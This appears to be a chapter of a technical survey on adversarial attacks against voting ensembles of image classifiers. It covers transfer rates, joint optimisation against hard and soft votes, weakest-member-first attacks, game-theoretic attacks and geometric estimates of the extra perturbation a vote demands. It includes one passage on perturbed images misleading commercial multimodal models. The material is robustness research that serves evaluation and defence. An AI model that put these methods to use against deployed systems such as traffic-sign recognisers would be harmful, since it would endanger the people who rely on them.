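The majority vote fails on 15 + 5 + 25 = 45 images. Multiplying the pairwise rates gives 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of images on which B and C both fail, and therefore 40 + 30 − 12 = 58% on which at least one of them fails. This overstates the failures under majority voting (58 instead of 45) and understates those under unanimity (12 instead of 25).

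Both errors come from assuming that B and C fail independently. Some photographs, such as those of a faded or distant sign, are probably easier to push over the decision boundary for every member. Overlapping failures make a majority vote harder to attack, because the attacker already has A's vote and needs only one more, so fooling both B and C on the same image is unnecessary. Under unanimity the attacker needs both, so the overlap makes the attack easier.

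When the attacker crafts images on a stand-in from outside the system, no member is already fooled at the start, and the pairwise rates are even less useful for predicting how often the majority vote fails. Suppose the stand-in's images fool each of A, B and C 40% of the time. If the failures were independent, a majority vote would fail on about 35% of images. But with the same three rates, it could fail on anywhere from 10% to 60%. The minimum occurs if every image fools either one member or all three, and the maximum if every image fools either two members or none.

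Anyone applying a published transfer rate to a vote also needs to check whether the fooled members output the same wrong label and which images the rate counts. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) counts only images that fooled the source model, while Wang and colleagues count all altered images. If an attack fools A on 80 of 100 images and half of those also fool B, the transfer rate is 50% by the 2016 definition, but only 40 of the 100 images fool both.

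Pairwise transfer rates can still help in choosing members. *TREND* (2020) picks the models with the lowest transfer between them, and Sharif and colleagues measured transfer among the members of n-ML. One set that TREND chose combined an ordinary network with two whose inputs were reduced to fewer brightness levels. At ε = 0.01, the set was 8.43 times as robust as the ordinary network alone, but only 1.30 times as robust as its best member.

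The pairwise rates are sometimes high enough to show that an attack would usually fool the vote. On the L2T images from the 2026 benchmark, ResNet-50 output the attacker's chosen label every time, and Swin did so on 84.3% of them. A majority vote of ResNet-50, ViT and Swin would therefore output that label on at least 84.3% of the images, whatever ViT did.

### Why surviving transfer says little about a joint attack

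In a transfer test, images crafted to fool member A can all fail to fool member B, even when a joint attack would find many images that fool both, because the attack on A did not optimize the images to cause errors in B.

Tramèr and colleagues built an example in which attacks don't transfer between two models, yet a single input can fool both. They added a signal to two centre pixels of MNIST digits. In a 3, one pixel was positive and the other negative, and in a 7 both had the same sign. A linear model can't use this signal, because it depends on the product of the two values, so it relied on the strokes. A quadratic model could use the product. Ordinary FGSM perturbations fooled only the linear model, and changing signs in the centre pixels fooled only the quadratic one, so the pair would have looked ideal in a transfer test. Applying both changes to the same digit fooled both models.

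The 2016 ImageNet results show a similar gap between ordinary networks. If ResNet-152, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were four members under a strict majority vote, three would have to give the same label. An image crafted on one member would then win the vote only if at least two of the others also gave the attacker's chosen label. The measured transfer rates were so low that this could have happened on at most 3 of the 100 images, whichever member was the source.

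Liu and colleagues also crafted images on those four networks together. The networks then output the attacker's chosen label on 84%, 81%, 99% and 77% of the 100 images, for a total of 341 votes. If n images received three or four of those votes and the rest received at most two, then 341 ≤ 4n + 2(100 − n), so n is at least 71. A majority vote would therefore have output the attacker's label on at least 71 images, compared with at most 3 under the single-source attack. The joint perturbations were somewhat larger, about 30 brightness steps compared with 23, but larger single-source perturbations had not made the chosen labels transfer any better.

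A defence that survives one transfer attack may not survive another. The defence that won the 2017 competition, a denoising network called HGD, cleans each image before classification. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences of this type can work against attackers with no access to the model, but fail against attackers who know about them. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, images crafted on ResNet-50 got past HGD 17.9% of the time when made with MI-FGSM and 98.1% of the time when made with OPS.

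### When transfer is the realistic threat

Transfer is the main threat when the weights stay secret and the attacker can't observe how the system responds to test images. The attacker then can't mount a joint attack on the real members and has to rely on substitute models.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that starts with 20 stand-in models and adjusts how much each one counts according to the target's responses. It produced successful targeted images after three queries on average. Someone who owns the same model of car could obtain that many responses by holding up printed signs. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if an attacker can use queries to copy the members closely, any weakness to white-box attacks becomes exploitable.

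Buying members from different suppliers makes it less likely that one leak exposes them all. An attacker who obtains A's weights but not B's or C's can still craft images on A and stand-ins for the other two, an approach between a transfer attack and a joint attack. Different suppliers may also build on the same public datasets or pre-trained networks, so their products can share weaknesses that no supplier knows about.

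In a 2024 scaling study, Liu and colleagues crafted images on 12 public CLIP encoders, networks that learn to match pictures with captions, and asked commercial models from different suppliers to describe the images. With a cat as the target and a perturbation budget of ε = 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned a cat for 99% of images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 91% and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 92%. The failure rates add up to 18%, so all three models mentioned a cat for at least 82% of images. At ε = 8/255 the rates were 58%, 56% and 40%, which guarantee only that two or more of the models mentioned a cat for at least 27% of images. A car was a harder target, with rates of 42% to 52% even at the larger budget.

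## How one input is optimised against all members and the vote

An attacker who has the weights of every member can mount a joint attack on the vote. Write Fᵢ(x) for the label that member i outputs and V for the voting rule. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ with

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and V(F₁(x + δ), …, Fₙ(x + δ)) ≠ y

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label t replaces "≠ y" with "= t".

PGD can't find δ from the vote alone. If a small change to the image lowers A's probability of "stop" from 0.94 to 0.93, A still outputs "stop" and the count stays at three to none. The vote's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and where a label flips, the count jumps and has no gradient. A common workaround is to compute gradients as if the non-differentiable step returned its input unchanged. Devvrit and colleagues point out that this works only when the step's output resembles its input.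 A vote count doesn't resemble its inputs the way a rounded number does.

The attacker instead follows the gradient of a surrogate loss and checks the real vote as the image changes. The attacker can try several surrogates and keep any image that works. But a poor surrogate loss can improve for hundreds of steps while the vote stays the same, and an evaluator who uses one will overstate robust accuracy.

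### Adding logits, probabilities or losses

The table gives four surrogate objectives for an attacker who wants any wrong label. Member i's logit for label c is fᵢ(c), and the probability it gives that label is pᵢ(c). The attacker maximises the first three objectives and minimises the last.

| Surrogate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Summed logits | cross-entropy loss of the single classifier Σ fᵢ |
| Averaged probabilities | −log((1/n) Σ pᵢ(y)) |
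| Summed losses | −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ(y) |
| Summed margins | Σ max(fᵢ(y) − largest other logit of member i, 0) |

Summing the logits turns the members into one large network, which any standard attack can target. According to Devvrit and colleagues, this was the only published method for attacking a hard vote before their work in 2020. Researchers had used it to break a voting defence whose members ran at different numerical precisions. The method targets the system's actual output when a soft vote adds logits, but it can fail against a hard vote because one member's very large logit can overturn the sum while the other two still output "stop".

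The choice between averaged probabilities and summed losses came up in the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues describe. The team that finished third in the targeted track wanted every member to output a chosen label t, so it lowered the loss for t. Jensen's inequality relates the two surrogates:

−log((1/n) Σ pᵢ(t)) ≤ −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ(t)

An attacker who pushes the summed loss down also forces the averaged-probability loss down. Suppose A and B give t a probability of 0.98 and C gives it 0.0001. The averaged-probability loss is 0.43, but the summed loss is 3.08 because C's low probability still raises it sharply.

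Under averaged probabilities, the gradient of each log pᵢ(t) is weighted in proportion to pᵢ(t), so C's share of the weight is about 1 in 20,000. Under summed losses, its share is a third. The competition team found that targeted attacks on summed losses did better than attacks on averaged probabilities after the same number of iterations. That advantage is useful when the attacker must fool every member to win a unanimous vote. In this example, A and B already give the attacker a majority, and optimising further against C could undo the attack on A and B.

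Jensen's inequality does not help in this way when the attacker wants any wrong label and therefore raises the loss. Suppose A is already wrong and gives the correct label, "stop", a probability of one in a million, while B and C give it 0.90. The vote is still "stop", and the loss on the averaged probability is only 0.51, even though the average of the three members' losses is 4.68. The attacker can raise that average further by making A even more wrong. The gradient steers the attack towards A because the slope of −log p with respect to the correct label's logit has size 1 − p, which is almost 1 for A and only 0.1 for B and C.

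Two competition teams reduced wasted effort by dropping members during the attack. At each step, the third-placed team left out of the sum any member whose loss was already small enough. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, noticed that undefended networks were fooled within three or four rounds and that keeping them in later rounds helped little, so he chose in advance which networks to include in each round.

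An attack that minimises the sum of the members' margins automatically drops members it has already fooled. A member's margin is the correct label's logit minus the largest of the others. If the correct label is "stop" and B's logits are 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit 80" and 0 for "yield", its margin is 3. Once another label has the highest logit, the formula sets B's contribution to zero, and B no longer affects the optimisation unless "stop" regains the lead. The margin comes from an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, usually called C&W, and Devvrit and colleagues sum it over the members in one of their attacks.

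### When one member's gradient dominates

Members can also have gradients of very different sizes, so that one of them decides the direction of almost every step. *TREND* calls this gradient domination and proposes taking the sign of each member's gradient before averaging. If gᵢ is member i's gradient, the usual rule and the new one are:

usual: sign((1/n) Σ gᵢ)

new: sign((1/n) Σ sign(gᵢ))

With an odd number of members, the new rule amounts to a majority vote on whether to raise or lower each pixel value. *TREND* also tests a stricter rule that changes a value only if all members agree. These invented gradients show how the three rules differ:

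| Pixel value | A | B | C | Usual rule | Signs first | Unanimous signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.10 | −0.20 | raise | lower | no change |
| 2 | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.30 | raise | raise | no change |
| 3 | −0.80 | −0.05 | −0.10 | lower | lower | lower |

The usual rule follows A every time. Taking signs first goes against A on the first value, where the signs for B and C both indicate a decrease.

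The study tested these rules against hard votes at ε = 0.01. Taking signs first made the attack succeed up to 1.56 times as often as the usual rule, with no extra computation. For a CIFAR-10 vote between an ordinary network and two with coarsely rounded inputs, the advantage had nearly disappeared by ε = 0.03, close to the usual budget of 8/255. The direction of each step seems to matter most when the budget is small.

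The unanimous rule became less effective as the ensembles grew. If the members' signs were random, three members would all agree on a quarter of the pixel values, and five would all agree on about 6%.

Averaging the signs of the members' gradients gives every member equal influence, including those that are already wrong. An older rule averages the gradients of only the members that voted for the winning label, which excludes the wrong members while the vote is still correct. This rule did worse than averaging signs in *TREND*'s tests, so members with large gradients dominating the average may have been a bigger problem for those ensembles than including members that were already wrong.

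Other attacks adjust the members' influence as they run. Rathbun and colleagues' MAGE moves the image along the sign of a weighted sum of gradients. After each step, it estimates how a change in each weight would have affected the attack's objective and updates the weights accordingly. For members that transform their input at random, it averages the gradient over several random draws. Yu and colleagues' MORA (2022) also reweights the members.

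### The attack as a game

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, study the random-selection rule, where the defender sets the probability of using each member and the attacker doesn't know which one will be used. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a member, the attacker picks a perturbation within the budget, and the attacker wins if that member is wrong.

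The attacker may need to randomise too. Suppose one perturbation fools only A, another fools only B, and no permitted perturbation fools both. Any fixed choice leaves the defender at least one member that isn't fooled. If the attacker picks each perturbation half the time, each member is wrong half the time. Perdomo and Singer therefore define the optimal attack as the probability distribution over perturbations that maximises the lowest error rate among the members.

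They compute it with a standard method called multiplicative weights:

1. Give each of the n members the weight 1/n.
2. Find the one perturbation that fools members with the largest total weight.
3. Multiply the weight of each fooled member by 1 − β, where β is a small number, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. The final attack draws one of the T perturbations at random.

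The method keeps shifting weight to members that earlier perturbations missed. For example, with three members and β = 0.2, if the first perturbation fools A and B, the weights become 0.31 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.38 for C. The attacker would then prefer a perturbation that fools A and C, with a total weight of 0.69, to another that fools A and B, with 0.62. After that choice, the weights become 0.29, 0.36 and 0.36, which favours a perturbation that fools B and C, if one exists.

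The proof guarantees that, with n members, 4 ln n / g² rounds are enough to get within g of the best possible error rate. For three members and g = 0.1, that is 440 rounds, but Perdomo and Singer used 30 in their experiments and found that the results settled quickly.

Drawing perturbations at random gains nothing on a single image against a hard vote, because each perturbation either changes the vote or doesn't. Step 2, which searches for one image that fools as many members as possible, is the useful part for a joint attack.

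#### Solving step 2 for linear classifiers

If all members are linear, the attacker can solve the problem exactly. With k labels, n members can produce kⁿ combinations of outputs, and the images that produce any one combination form a convex region. Finding the smallest perturbation that reaches a convex region is a routine optimisation problem, so the attacker can solve it for every region and pick the best result that fits the budget. With ten labels, three members give 1,000 regions and five give 100,000. For a fixed number of members, the total computation grows only polynomially with the number of pixels.

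The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of members, and Perdomo and Singer show that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a permitted perturbation can fool members whose selection probabilities add up to exactly a given number B, so no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem is known. Their proof uses classifiers that each depend on a different input value, so the attacker can fool any subset of them. The attacker must then choose numbers from a list that add up to exactly B, which is the Subset Sum problem.

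In that construction, however, the attacker could easily fool every classifier at once. The proof therefore shows only that causing an exact amount of error is hard, not that causing the most error is hard. Causing the most error is probably hard too, because satisfying as many linear inequalities as possible is also a known NP-hard problem. For a perception system with three or five members, the number of combinations is manageable, and the greater obstacle is that neural networks aren't linear.

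Perdomo and Singer also give a faster method based on a reverse hinge loss. For a linear classifier with two labels, written +1 and −1, the loss for member i is

max(y(wᵢ · (x + δ) + bᵢ), 0)

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the member's weights and offset. It is positive while the member is right and zero once the member is wrong. The attacker runs PGD to lower the weighted sum of these losses. Each loss is convex, so their sum is convex too and PGD can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If some permitted perturbation fools every member, the method gets as close to it as the attacker likes.

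An attack on the averaged classifier lacks this property. Its gradient always includes wᵢ for every member, fooled or not, so fooled members keep moving the image in directions that no longer help. The average can also be wrong because a few members are very wrong while most are still right.

The guarantee covers only the case in which the attacker can fool all the members. Beating a majority vote requires fooling fewer of them, but the attacker can apply the method to one majority at a time. With three linear members and two labels, the attacker runs it on A and B, then on A and C, then on B and C. If any pair has a perturbation that fools both members, one of the three runs will approach it. The number of majorities grows quickly, from 3 for three members to 35 for seven and 352,716 for 21.

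#### Results on linear classifiers and ImageNet networks

For neural networks, Perdomo and Singer replace the linear score with the margin z between the correct logit and the largest other logit. They pass it through an S-shaped curve that levels off towards 1:

max(2/(1 + e^(−z)) − 1, 0)

A member with z = 1 has a slope of 0.39 on this curve, while a member with z = 6 has a slope of about 0.005. PGD therefore concentrates on members that are close to changing their label. The sum is no longer convex, so PGD is not guaranteed to succeed.

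They tested the method on five ImageNet networks (two ResNets, two VGGs and a DenseNet), with 100 images that all five classified correctly and an L2 budget of 0.8. The second and third columns below are derived from the published averages. The last column gives the limits those averages place on a five-member majority vote.

| Attack | Correct outputs, out of 500 | Images on which at least one member was right | Images on which the correct label kept a majority |
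|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single member | 351 | 99 | at least 51 |
| Attack on averaged logits | 131 | 55 | at most 38 |
| Summed reverse hinge losses, one perturbation | 81 | 36 | at most 22 |

The joint attack denied the correct label a majority on at least 78 images, compared with at most 49 for the attack on a single member. The figure of 78 follows from the 81 correct outputs, which all came from 36 images. Each of those images has at least one correct output, which leaves 45 others, and an image needs two of these to reach a majority of three. At most 22 images can therefore have a correct majority, leaving at least 78 without one.

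The advantage of Perdomo and Singer's method over the averaged-logit attack may come partly from running more iterations. They ran their method for 40 iterations, but for the averaged-logit attack they tried only values near a published setting of five. Running 30 rounds of multiplicative weights lowered average accuracy only from 16.2% to 15.1%, but it lowered the accuracy of a defender who can choose the best member for each image from 36% to 24.2%.

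A second experiment used five linear digit classifiers, each trained on a different random quarter of the pixels. An attack on any one classifier was nearly useless against the rest. Even with an L2 budget of 40, at least one classifier was still right on 99% of images, whereas the joint attacks worked with a budget of 1.3. To match the full randomised attack, the attack on the averaged classifier needed a perturbation 62% larger, and the best single perturbation had to be 20% larger.

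The digit experiment also shows how much weaker an attack can be when it optimises a surrogate. Perdomo and Singer chose a budget too small to fool every member on every image. When they solved step 2 exactly, the randomised attack reduced the best member's accuracy to 16.8%. When they used PGD on the surrogate instead, that accuracy was 52%, only slightly below the 55% from attacking the averaged classifier. PGD missed the stronger attacks even though the members were linear. No exact solution is available for large neural networks, so an evaluator can't measure the gap there.

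#### Games between whole attacks and defences

Rathbun and colleagues study a similar game in their GaME framework, with fixed lists of attacks and defences. The defences include single members and votes among several members, and the attacks include joint attacks such as MAGE. They measure robust accuracy for every pairing, then use linear programming to find the best probabilities for each side to use when choosing from its list. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the resulting mixture of defences reached 24.5% robust accuracy, compared with 11% for the best single defence. These figures hold only for the listed attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them.

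MAGE also has a version for votes that can abstain. The attacker first tries to cause any error. If the vote abstains or stays correct, the attacker collects the wrong labels that individual members output, then runs a new attack against all the members for each of those labels. The attacker therefore tries only labels that at least one member already favours, instead of every label. This raised the attack's success rate by 50% on CIFAR-10 and 85.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

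### Attacking the weakest member first

Devvrit and colleagues designed their main attack for hard votes. At each step, the attacker runs the image through all members and stops if the vote is already wrong. Otherwise, the attacker picks, from the members that still output the correct label, the one that gives that label the lowest probability. The attacker takes one small step against that member, projects the image back into the perturbation budget and starts again.

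The following trace uses invented numbers for an altered stop sign. Each entry is one member's probability of "stop", and an asterisk means the member now outputs "speed limit 80".

| Step | Member attacked | A | B | C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | stop, 3 to 0 |
| 1 | B | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.78 | stop, 3 to 0 |
| 2 | B | 0.87 | 0.38* | 0.74 | stop, 2 to 1 |
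| 3 | C | 0.86 | 0.42* | 0.57 | stop, 2 to 1 |
| 4 | C | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.41* | stop, 2 to 1 |
| 5 | B | 0.83 | 0.40* | 0.45* | speed limit 80, 2 to 1 |

B starts as the weakest member and flips after two steps. The attacker then turns to C. The steps against C also push B back towards "stop", and by step 4 B is right again. B is now the weaker of the two members that are still right, so the attacker returns to it, and this time C stays wrong. The attacker never targets A, whose vote isn't needed.

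The recovery at step 4 shows the method's main weakness. Each step uses one member's gradient and ignores its effect on the others, so the attack can go back and forth between two members until it runs out of steps. The choice of target is also greedy. B and C may have the lowest probabilities but need opposite changes to the image, when similar changes might have fooled both A and B.

The basic method also doesn't push the fooled members towards the same wrong label. If B had ended on "yield", all three labels would have differed, and the random tie-break would still have picked "stop" a third of the time. Devvrit and colleagues' robust accuracy may therefore include some images that the vote got right by luck. A voter that abstained on ties would not have output the correct label for any of those images.

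Devvrit and colleagues' other two attacks use summed margins. The first lowers the sum over all members, and the second lowers it over just enough members to overturn the vote, repeating this for every group of that size. An ensemble of three has three pairs to try, including the A and B pair that the greedy method might overlook. An ensemble of nine would have 126 groups of five, which is why they recommend the second attack only for small ensembles.

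The reported accuracy is the lowest that any one pair's attack produced. An attacker who tried all three pairs' attacks on each image and kept whichever worked would bring accuracy down to that level or lower.

### What the attacks achieved against real votes

Devvrit and colleagues compared these methods on votes among CIFAR-10 models that were all adversarially trained. They used three training recipes, PGD, TRADES and MART, so "PGD" here names both an attack and a model trained on its examples. They give the budget as 8/255 in their introduction and as a slightly smaller 0.03 in their experimental settings.

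The table shows robust accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. FAB, part of AutoAttack, searches for the nearest input that gets a different label. B&B follows the decision boundary to find a point closer to the original input. RayS needs only the system's output labels, not gradients.

| Attack | Three TRADES | Two TRADES and PGD | PGD, MART and TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
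| FAB on summed logits | 70.1 | 76.92 | 77.05 |
| AutoAttack on summed logits | 58.85 | 64.95 | 65.22 |
| PGD on summed logits | 57.18 | 62.82 | 63.18 |
| RayS on the vote's output | 62.6 | 61.6 | 62.57 |
| Summed margins, all members | 58.6 | 60.46 | 61.26 |
| Summed margins, worst pair | 58.28 | 58.83 | 60.59 |
| PGD, weakest first | 58.88 | 59.8 | 63.29 |
| FAB, weakest first | 56.62 | 57.54 | 59.03 |
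| B&B, weakest first | 56.9 | 57.56 | 58.68 |
| AutoAttack, weakest first | 54.9 | 56.03 | 57.32 |

The choice of surrogate changes the apparent robustness of the mixed vote by nearly eight points. AutoAttack on summed logits left it at 65.22%, while weakest-first AutoAttack reduced it to 57.32%. Voting therefore appears to gain more than ten points over MART, the best member at 54.86%, under the first attack, but about 2.5 points under the second.

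Summed logits were a much better surrogate for the three TRADES models, where the two attacks differed by about four points. Models trained the same way tend to fail on the same inputs, so an image that fools their sum usually fools most of them. In the mixed group, the PGD model's logits were often enough to change the summed prediction, which is why the ensemble that added logits scored only 51.9%. If that figure and the 65.22% come from the same images, at least 13% of those images fooled the sum but not the hard vote.

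AutoAttack did worse than plain PGD on summed logits, although it is normally the stronger attack. This is probably because AutoAttack stops perturbing an image once the summed logits give the wrong class. Plain PGD always runs for 150 iterations, so it may also push the image over a second member's decision boundary.

Attacking the weakest member first doesn't fully explain the best result, because it caused a large drop only when combined with stronger attacks. With plain PGD, it left the mixed vote at 63.29%, about the same as PGD on summed logits. AutoAttack includes a search that aims at specific wrong labels, and here it tried all nine for each image. That could help make two members agree on a wrong label, though the study doesn't test this explanation separately.

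Devvrit and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four components because the full version was slow. On a sample of 1,000 images, the two omitted components found only one more adversarial example. They included RayS to check for gradient masking, and it did worse than the best gradient attacks, as one would expect if the gradients were giving useful directions.

Stronger attacks also reduced the apparent benefit of voting among similar models, because most of it had come from the weakness of the earlier joint attacks. Under the five attacks that Devvrit and colleagues tried first, the vote of three TRADES models scored 57.14%, about three points above the 53.97% of a single model. Weakest-first AutoAttack cut the vote to 54.9%, less than a point above the 54.08% that a single model scored under AutoAttack.

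#### Choosing members for the vote

To see whether different training recipes lead to different weaknesses, Devvrit and colleagues attacked the two models in each pair separately and measured the angle between the resulting perturbations. The cosine of that angle is 1 for perturbations in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Under a PGD attack, it averaged 0.48 to 0.51 for models trained with the same recipe, except for two PGD-trained models, which averaged 0.24. For models trained with different recipes, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.44. The PGD-trained model's perturbations differ from those of every other model, including another PGD-trained one, so its value to a vote may not depend on pairing it with a model trained differently.

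Among groups of models trained the same way, the three PGD models gained the most from voting. Under the first five attacks, their vote scored 54.15%, compared with 49.1% for one model. They still scored below the other groups because each member was weaker. Changing a setting within one recipe had a smaller effect. Replacing one of three TRADES models with versions trained to emphasise robustness less raised the vote's score from 56.89% to 57.55%, even though that member's own robust accuracy fell from about 53% to 50%.

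They then looked for the best three members among seven kinds of model. Running a full attack on all 35 possible votes takes a lot of computation, so they tried a transfer test as a shortcut. They crafted adversarial images on individual models, showed all the images to all the models, and ranked each possible vote by how many images at least two of its members classified correctly. This ranking agreed only moderately with the one from the joint attacks. The agreement was 0.53 for AutoAttack and 0.50 for FAB, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The best vote was always among the top three, so the shortcut could narrow the choice but not replace the joint attack.

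The best vote combined TRADES-AWP, PGD+HE and the plain PGD model, even though the plain PGD model alone scored 46.94%, the lowest of all seven models. The vote's robust accuracy under weakest-first AutoAttack was 59.84%, compared with 57.6% for TRADES-AWP, its best member. Voting helped more when no member was far ahead of the others. Without TRADES-AWP in the pool, the best vote reached 59.2%, 4.3 points above the best remaining model.

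The 2.2-point gain over TRADES-AWP is uncertain because robustness figures for hard votes are less reliable than those for single models. Many researchers have worked on attacks against single models, and recent improvements have been small. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks and lowered AutoAttack's figures for top-ranked CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.99 points. Attacks on hard votes have received far less work, and in this study changing the surrogate changed one vote's result by 7.9 points. An attack that found adversarial examples against the best vote for another 2.3% of the test images would erase its advantage over its best member.

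## How much extra perturbation and computation a vote demands

An attacker who has to fool two members instead of one needs a larger perturbation, more computation and usually an attack written for the vote. The formulas and worked numbers below use simple geometry to estimate the extra perturbation for linear members, and show how it depends on the design of the vote. This is an original calculation, not a published result, and real networks can differ substantially from these estimates.

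### Fooling several linear members

Suppose every member has a flat decision boundary at the same L2 distance m from the image. Let uᵢ be the unit vector pointing from the image straight towards member i's boundary, and suppose any two of these vectors have cosine similarity ρ. A perturbation δ fools member i if uᵢ · δ ≥ m.

If ρ = 0, an attacker who wants to fool both A and B must move the image a distance m in A's direction and m in B's direction, which is perpendicular to A's. By Pythagoras, the total length is √2 · m, or about 1.41m.

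For k members, adding up the k conditions gives (Σuᵢ) · δ ≥ km. The vector Σuᵢ has length √(k + k(k−1)ρ), so δ can't satisfy this unless its own length is at least km divided by that number. This simplifies to

smallest ‖δ‖ = m · √(k / (1 + (k−1)ρ))

A perturbation in the direction of Σuᵢ achieves this minimum, because it moves equally far towards all k boundaries. The table gives the factor by which the perturbation must exceed m.

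| Members to fool | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| 3 of 3, or 3 of 5 | 1.73 | 1.46 | 1.22 |
| 5 of 9 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| 11 of 21 | 3.32 | 1.91 | 1.35 |
| Limit as members are added | none | 2.24 | 1.41 |

For any positive ρ, the factor never exceeds 1/√ρ, however many members the designer adds. Devvrit and colleagues measured cosines of about 0.2 to 0.5 between perturbations of robust CIFAR-10 models, so the last two columns apply. At ρ = 0.5, going from three members to nine triples the hardware and raises the factor by 12%. Keeping three members and reducing ρ from 0.5 to 0.2 gives the same increase.

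If the cosines between members' gradients were negative, the attacker would need a larger perturbation. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, propose training members so that no small perturbation lowers every member's confidence in the correct label. Three members can achieve this if their gradients lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If there were only two labels, linear members arranged like this could never all be wrong at once, so a unanimous vote could never give a wrong output. A majority vote gains much less, because the cosine between any two members is −0.5 and the attacker can fool a pair with a perturbation of length 2m. No other arrangement of three such members would require a longer perturbation, because three vectors can't all have pairwise cosines below −0.5.

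Adam and Speciel rate an ensemble by the share of all directions that lower every member's confidence. For two members whose gradients meet at an angle θ, the share is (π − θ)/2π, which is 25% for perpendicular gradients and 33% at ρ = 0.5. For n perpendicular gradients, it is 1/2ⁿ. This rating doesn't apply to majority votes. With an odd number of linear members, half of all directions lower the confidence of a majority, whatever the angles, because if a direction lowers the confidence of only a minority, the opposite direction lowers the confidence of the rest.

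The share of directions is also a poor guide to the length of the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical random direction is almost perpendicular to any given gradient, and an attacker following it would have to go about √3,072 ≈ 55 times as far as m to reach the boundary. Adam and Speciel caution against comparing ensembles by this rating alone. Three copies of one adversarially trained model get a poor rating of ½, yet they may well resist attack better than three ordinary models rated at about ⅛.

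### Unequal distances and other norms

Members are rarely all equally far from their boundaries. Let sᵢ be the amount by which member i's logit for the correct label exceeds its logit for the wrong one, and let gᵢ be the gradient along which that gap closes, so that δ fools the member if gᵢ · δ ≥ sᵢ. The smallest perturbation that fools every member of a group G is then

cost(G) = max over λ of (Σ λᵢsᵢ) / ‖Σ λᵢgᵢ‖\*

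where the weights λᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1. The star marks the dual norm. For an L2 budget this is the L2 norm again, and for an L∞ budget it is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values.

Each choice of weights turns the group into one averaged linear classifier, and the fraction is the distance to that classifier's boundary. A perturbation that fools every member of the group also fools every such average, so it must be at least as long as the largest of these distances. By convex duality, that length is also enough. If some average has a gradient of zero while its gap is positive, no perturbation fools the whole group. To beat a vote, the attacker considers every group large enough to win and picks the one that the smallest perturbation can fool.

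Perdomo and Singer's exact attack on linear members solves the same problem directly, as a quadratic programme for L2 and a set of linear inequalities for L∞. Each member adds one inequality for every label it must not output, so three members and ten labels give 27 inequalities for each combination of outputs.

Suppose the boundaries of A, B and C lie at L2 distances 1, 2 and 3, with ρ = 0.2. A and B are the easiest pair to fool together. The formula, with weights of ¼ on A and ¾ on B, gives a minimum perturbation of 2.09, barely more than the 2 needed to fool B alone. At ρ = 0.5 the minimum is exactly 2, because a perturbation that just fools B also fools A. Fooling a three-member majority vote therefore takes a perturbation of roughly the middle distance, which in this example is less than the 3 needed to fool C alone.

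That doesn't make C the better choice if a different member is strongest on each image. Suppose the distances 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the members at random for each image. With a budget of 1.5, the attacker fools any single member on a third of the images and never fools the vote. With a budget of 2.5, the attacker fools any single member on two thirds of the images and the vote on all of them. Voting can raise robust accuracy at one budget and lower it at another, so a test at a single ε may be misleading.

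Under an L∞ budget, the angle between two gradients is no longer enough to determine how much extra perturbation a joint attack needs. The table compares three pairs of members that all have ρ = 0 and equal distances.

| Gradients of A and B | Factor under L2 | Factor under L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| On separate pixels | 1.41 | 1 |
| On all pixels, with independent bell-curve values | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| On all pixels, equal in size, with unrelated signs | 1.41 | 2 |

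In the first row, the attacker can fool B without a larger perturbation budget. An L∞ budget lets every pixel value change by up to ε, so changing the pixels that B depends on does not weaken the attack on A. In the last row, fooling the different members requires opposite changes on half the pixels, and the attacker needs twice the budget to compensate.

Giving members different parts of the image may therefore protect a system against L2 attacks but do almost nothing against L∞ attacks. The digit classifiers that Perdomo and Singer trained on different random quarters of the pixels are close to the case in the first row. Attacks on one of them hardly affected the rest under an L2 budget, but an L∞ attacker could probably have fooled all five with little extra perturbation.

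### When a soft vote costs more than a hard vote

In the same linear model, fooling a soft vote that adds logits can take a larger perturbation than fooling a majority vote. If N members have equal gaps and gradients of equal size, the sum changes sign when (Σuᵢ) · δ ≥ Nm. The smallest perturbation that achieves this is also the smallest that fools all N members, and its size is m · √(N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)). For three members at ρ = 0.2, the soft vote requires 1.46m and the majority vote 1.29m.

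The advantage disappears if one member has much larger logits. Multiplying all of A's logits by c leaves its labels and its distance from the boundary unchanged, but gives it c times the influence on the sum. For three members, the soft vote then costs

m · (c + 2) / √(c² + 2 + 4cρ + 2ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, this falls from 1.46m for c = 1 to 1.14m for c = 10, and it approaches m as c grows, because the attacker is in effect attacking A alone. For every ρ below 1, it equals the perturbation needed to beat the majority vote when c = 4. The majority vote is therefore harder to beat once A's logits are more than four times as large as those of B and C.

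The soft vote is even easier to fool if the loud member, A, is also the weakest. With c = 10, ρ = 0.2 and A's boundary at half the distance of the other two, fooling the soft vote takes a perturbation of 0.67m, less than fooling B or C alone. Fooling the majority vote still takes 1.05m.

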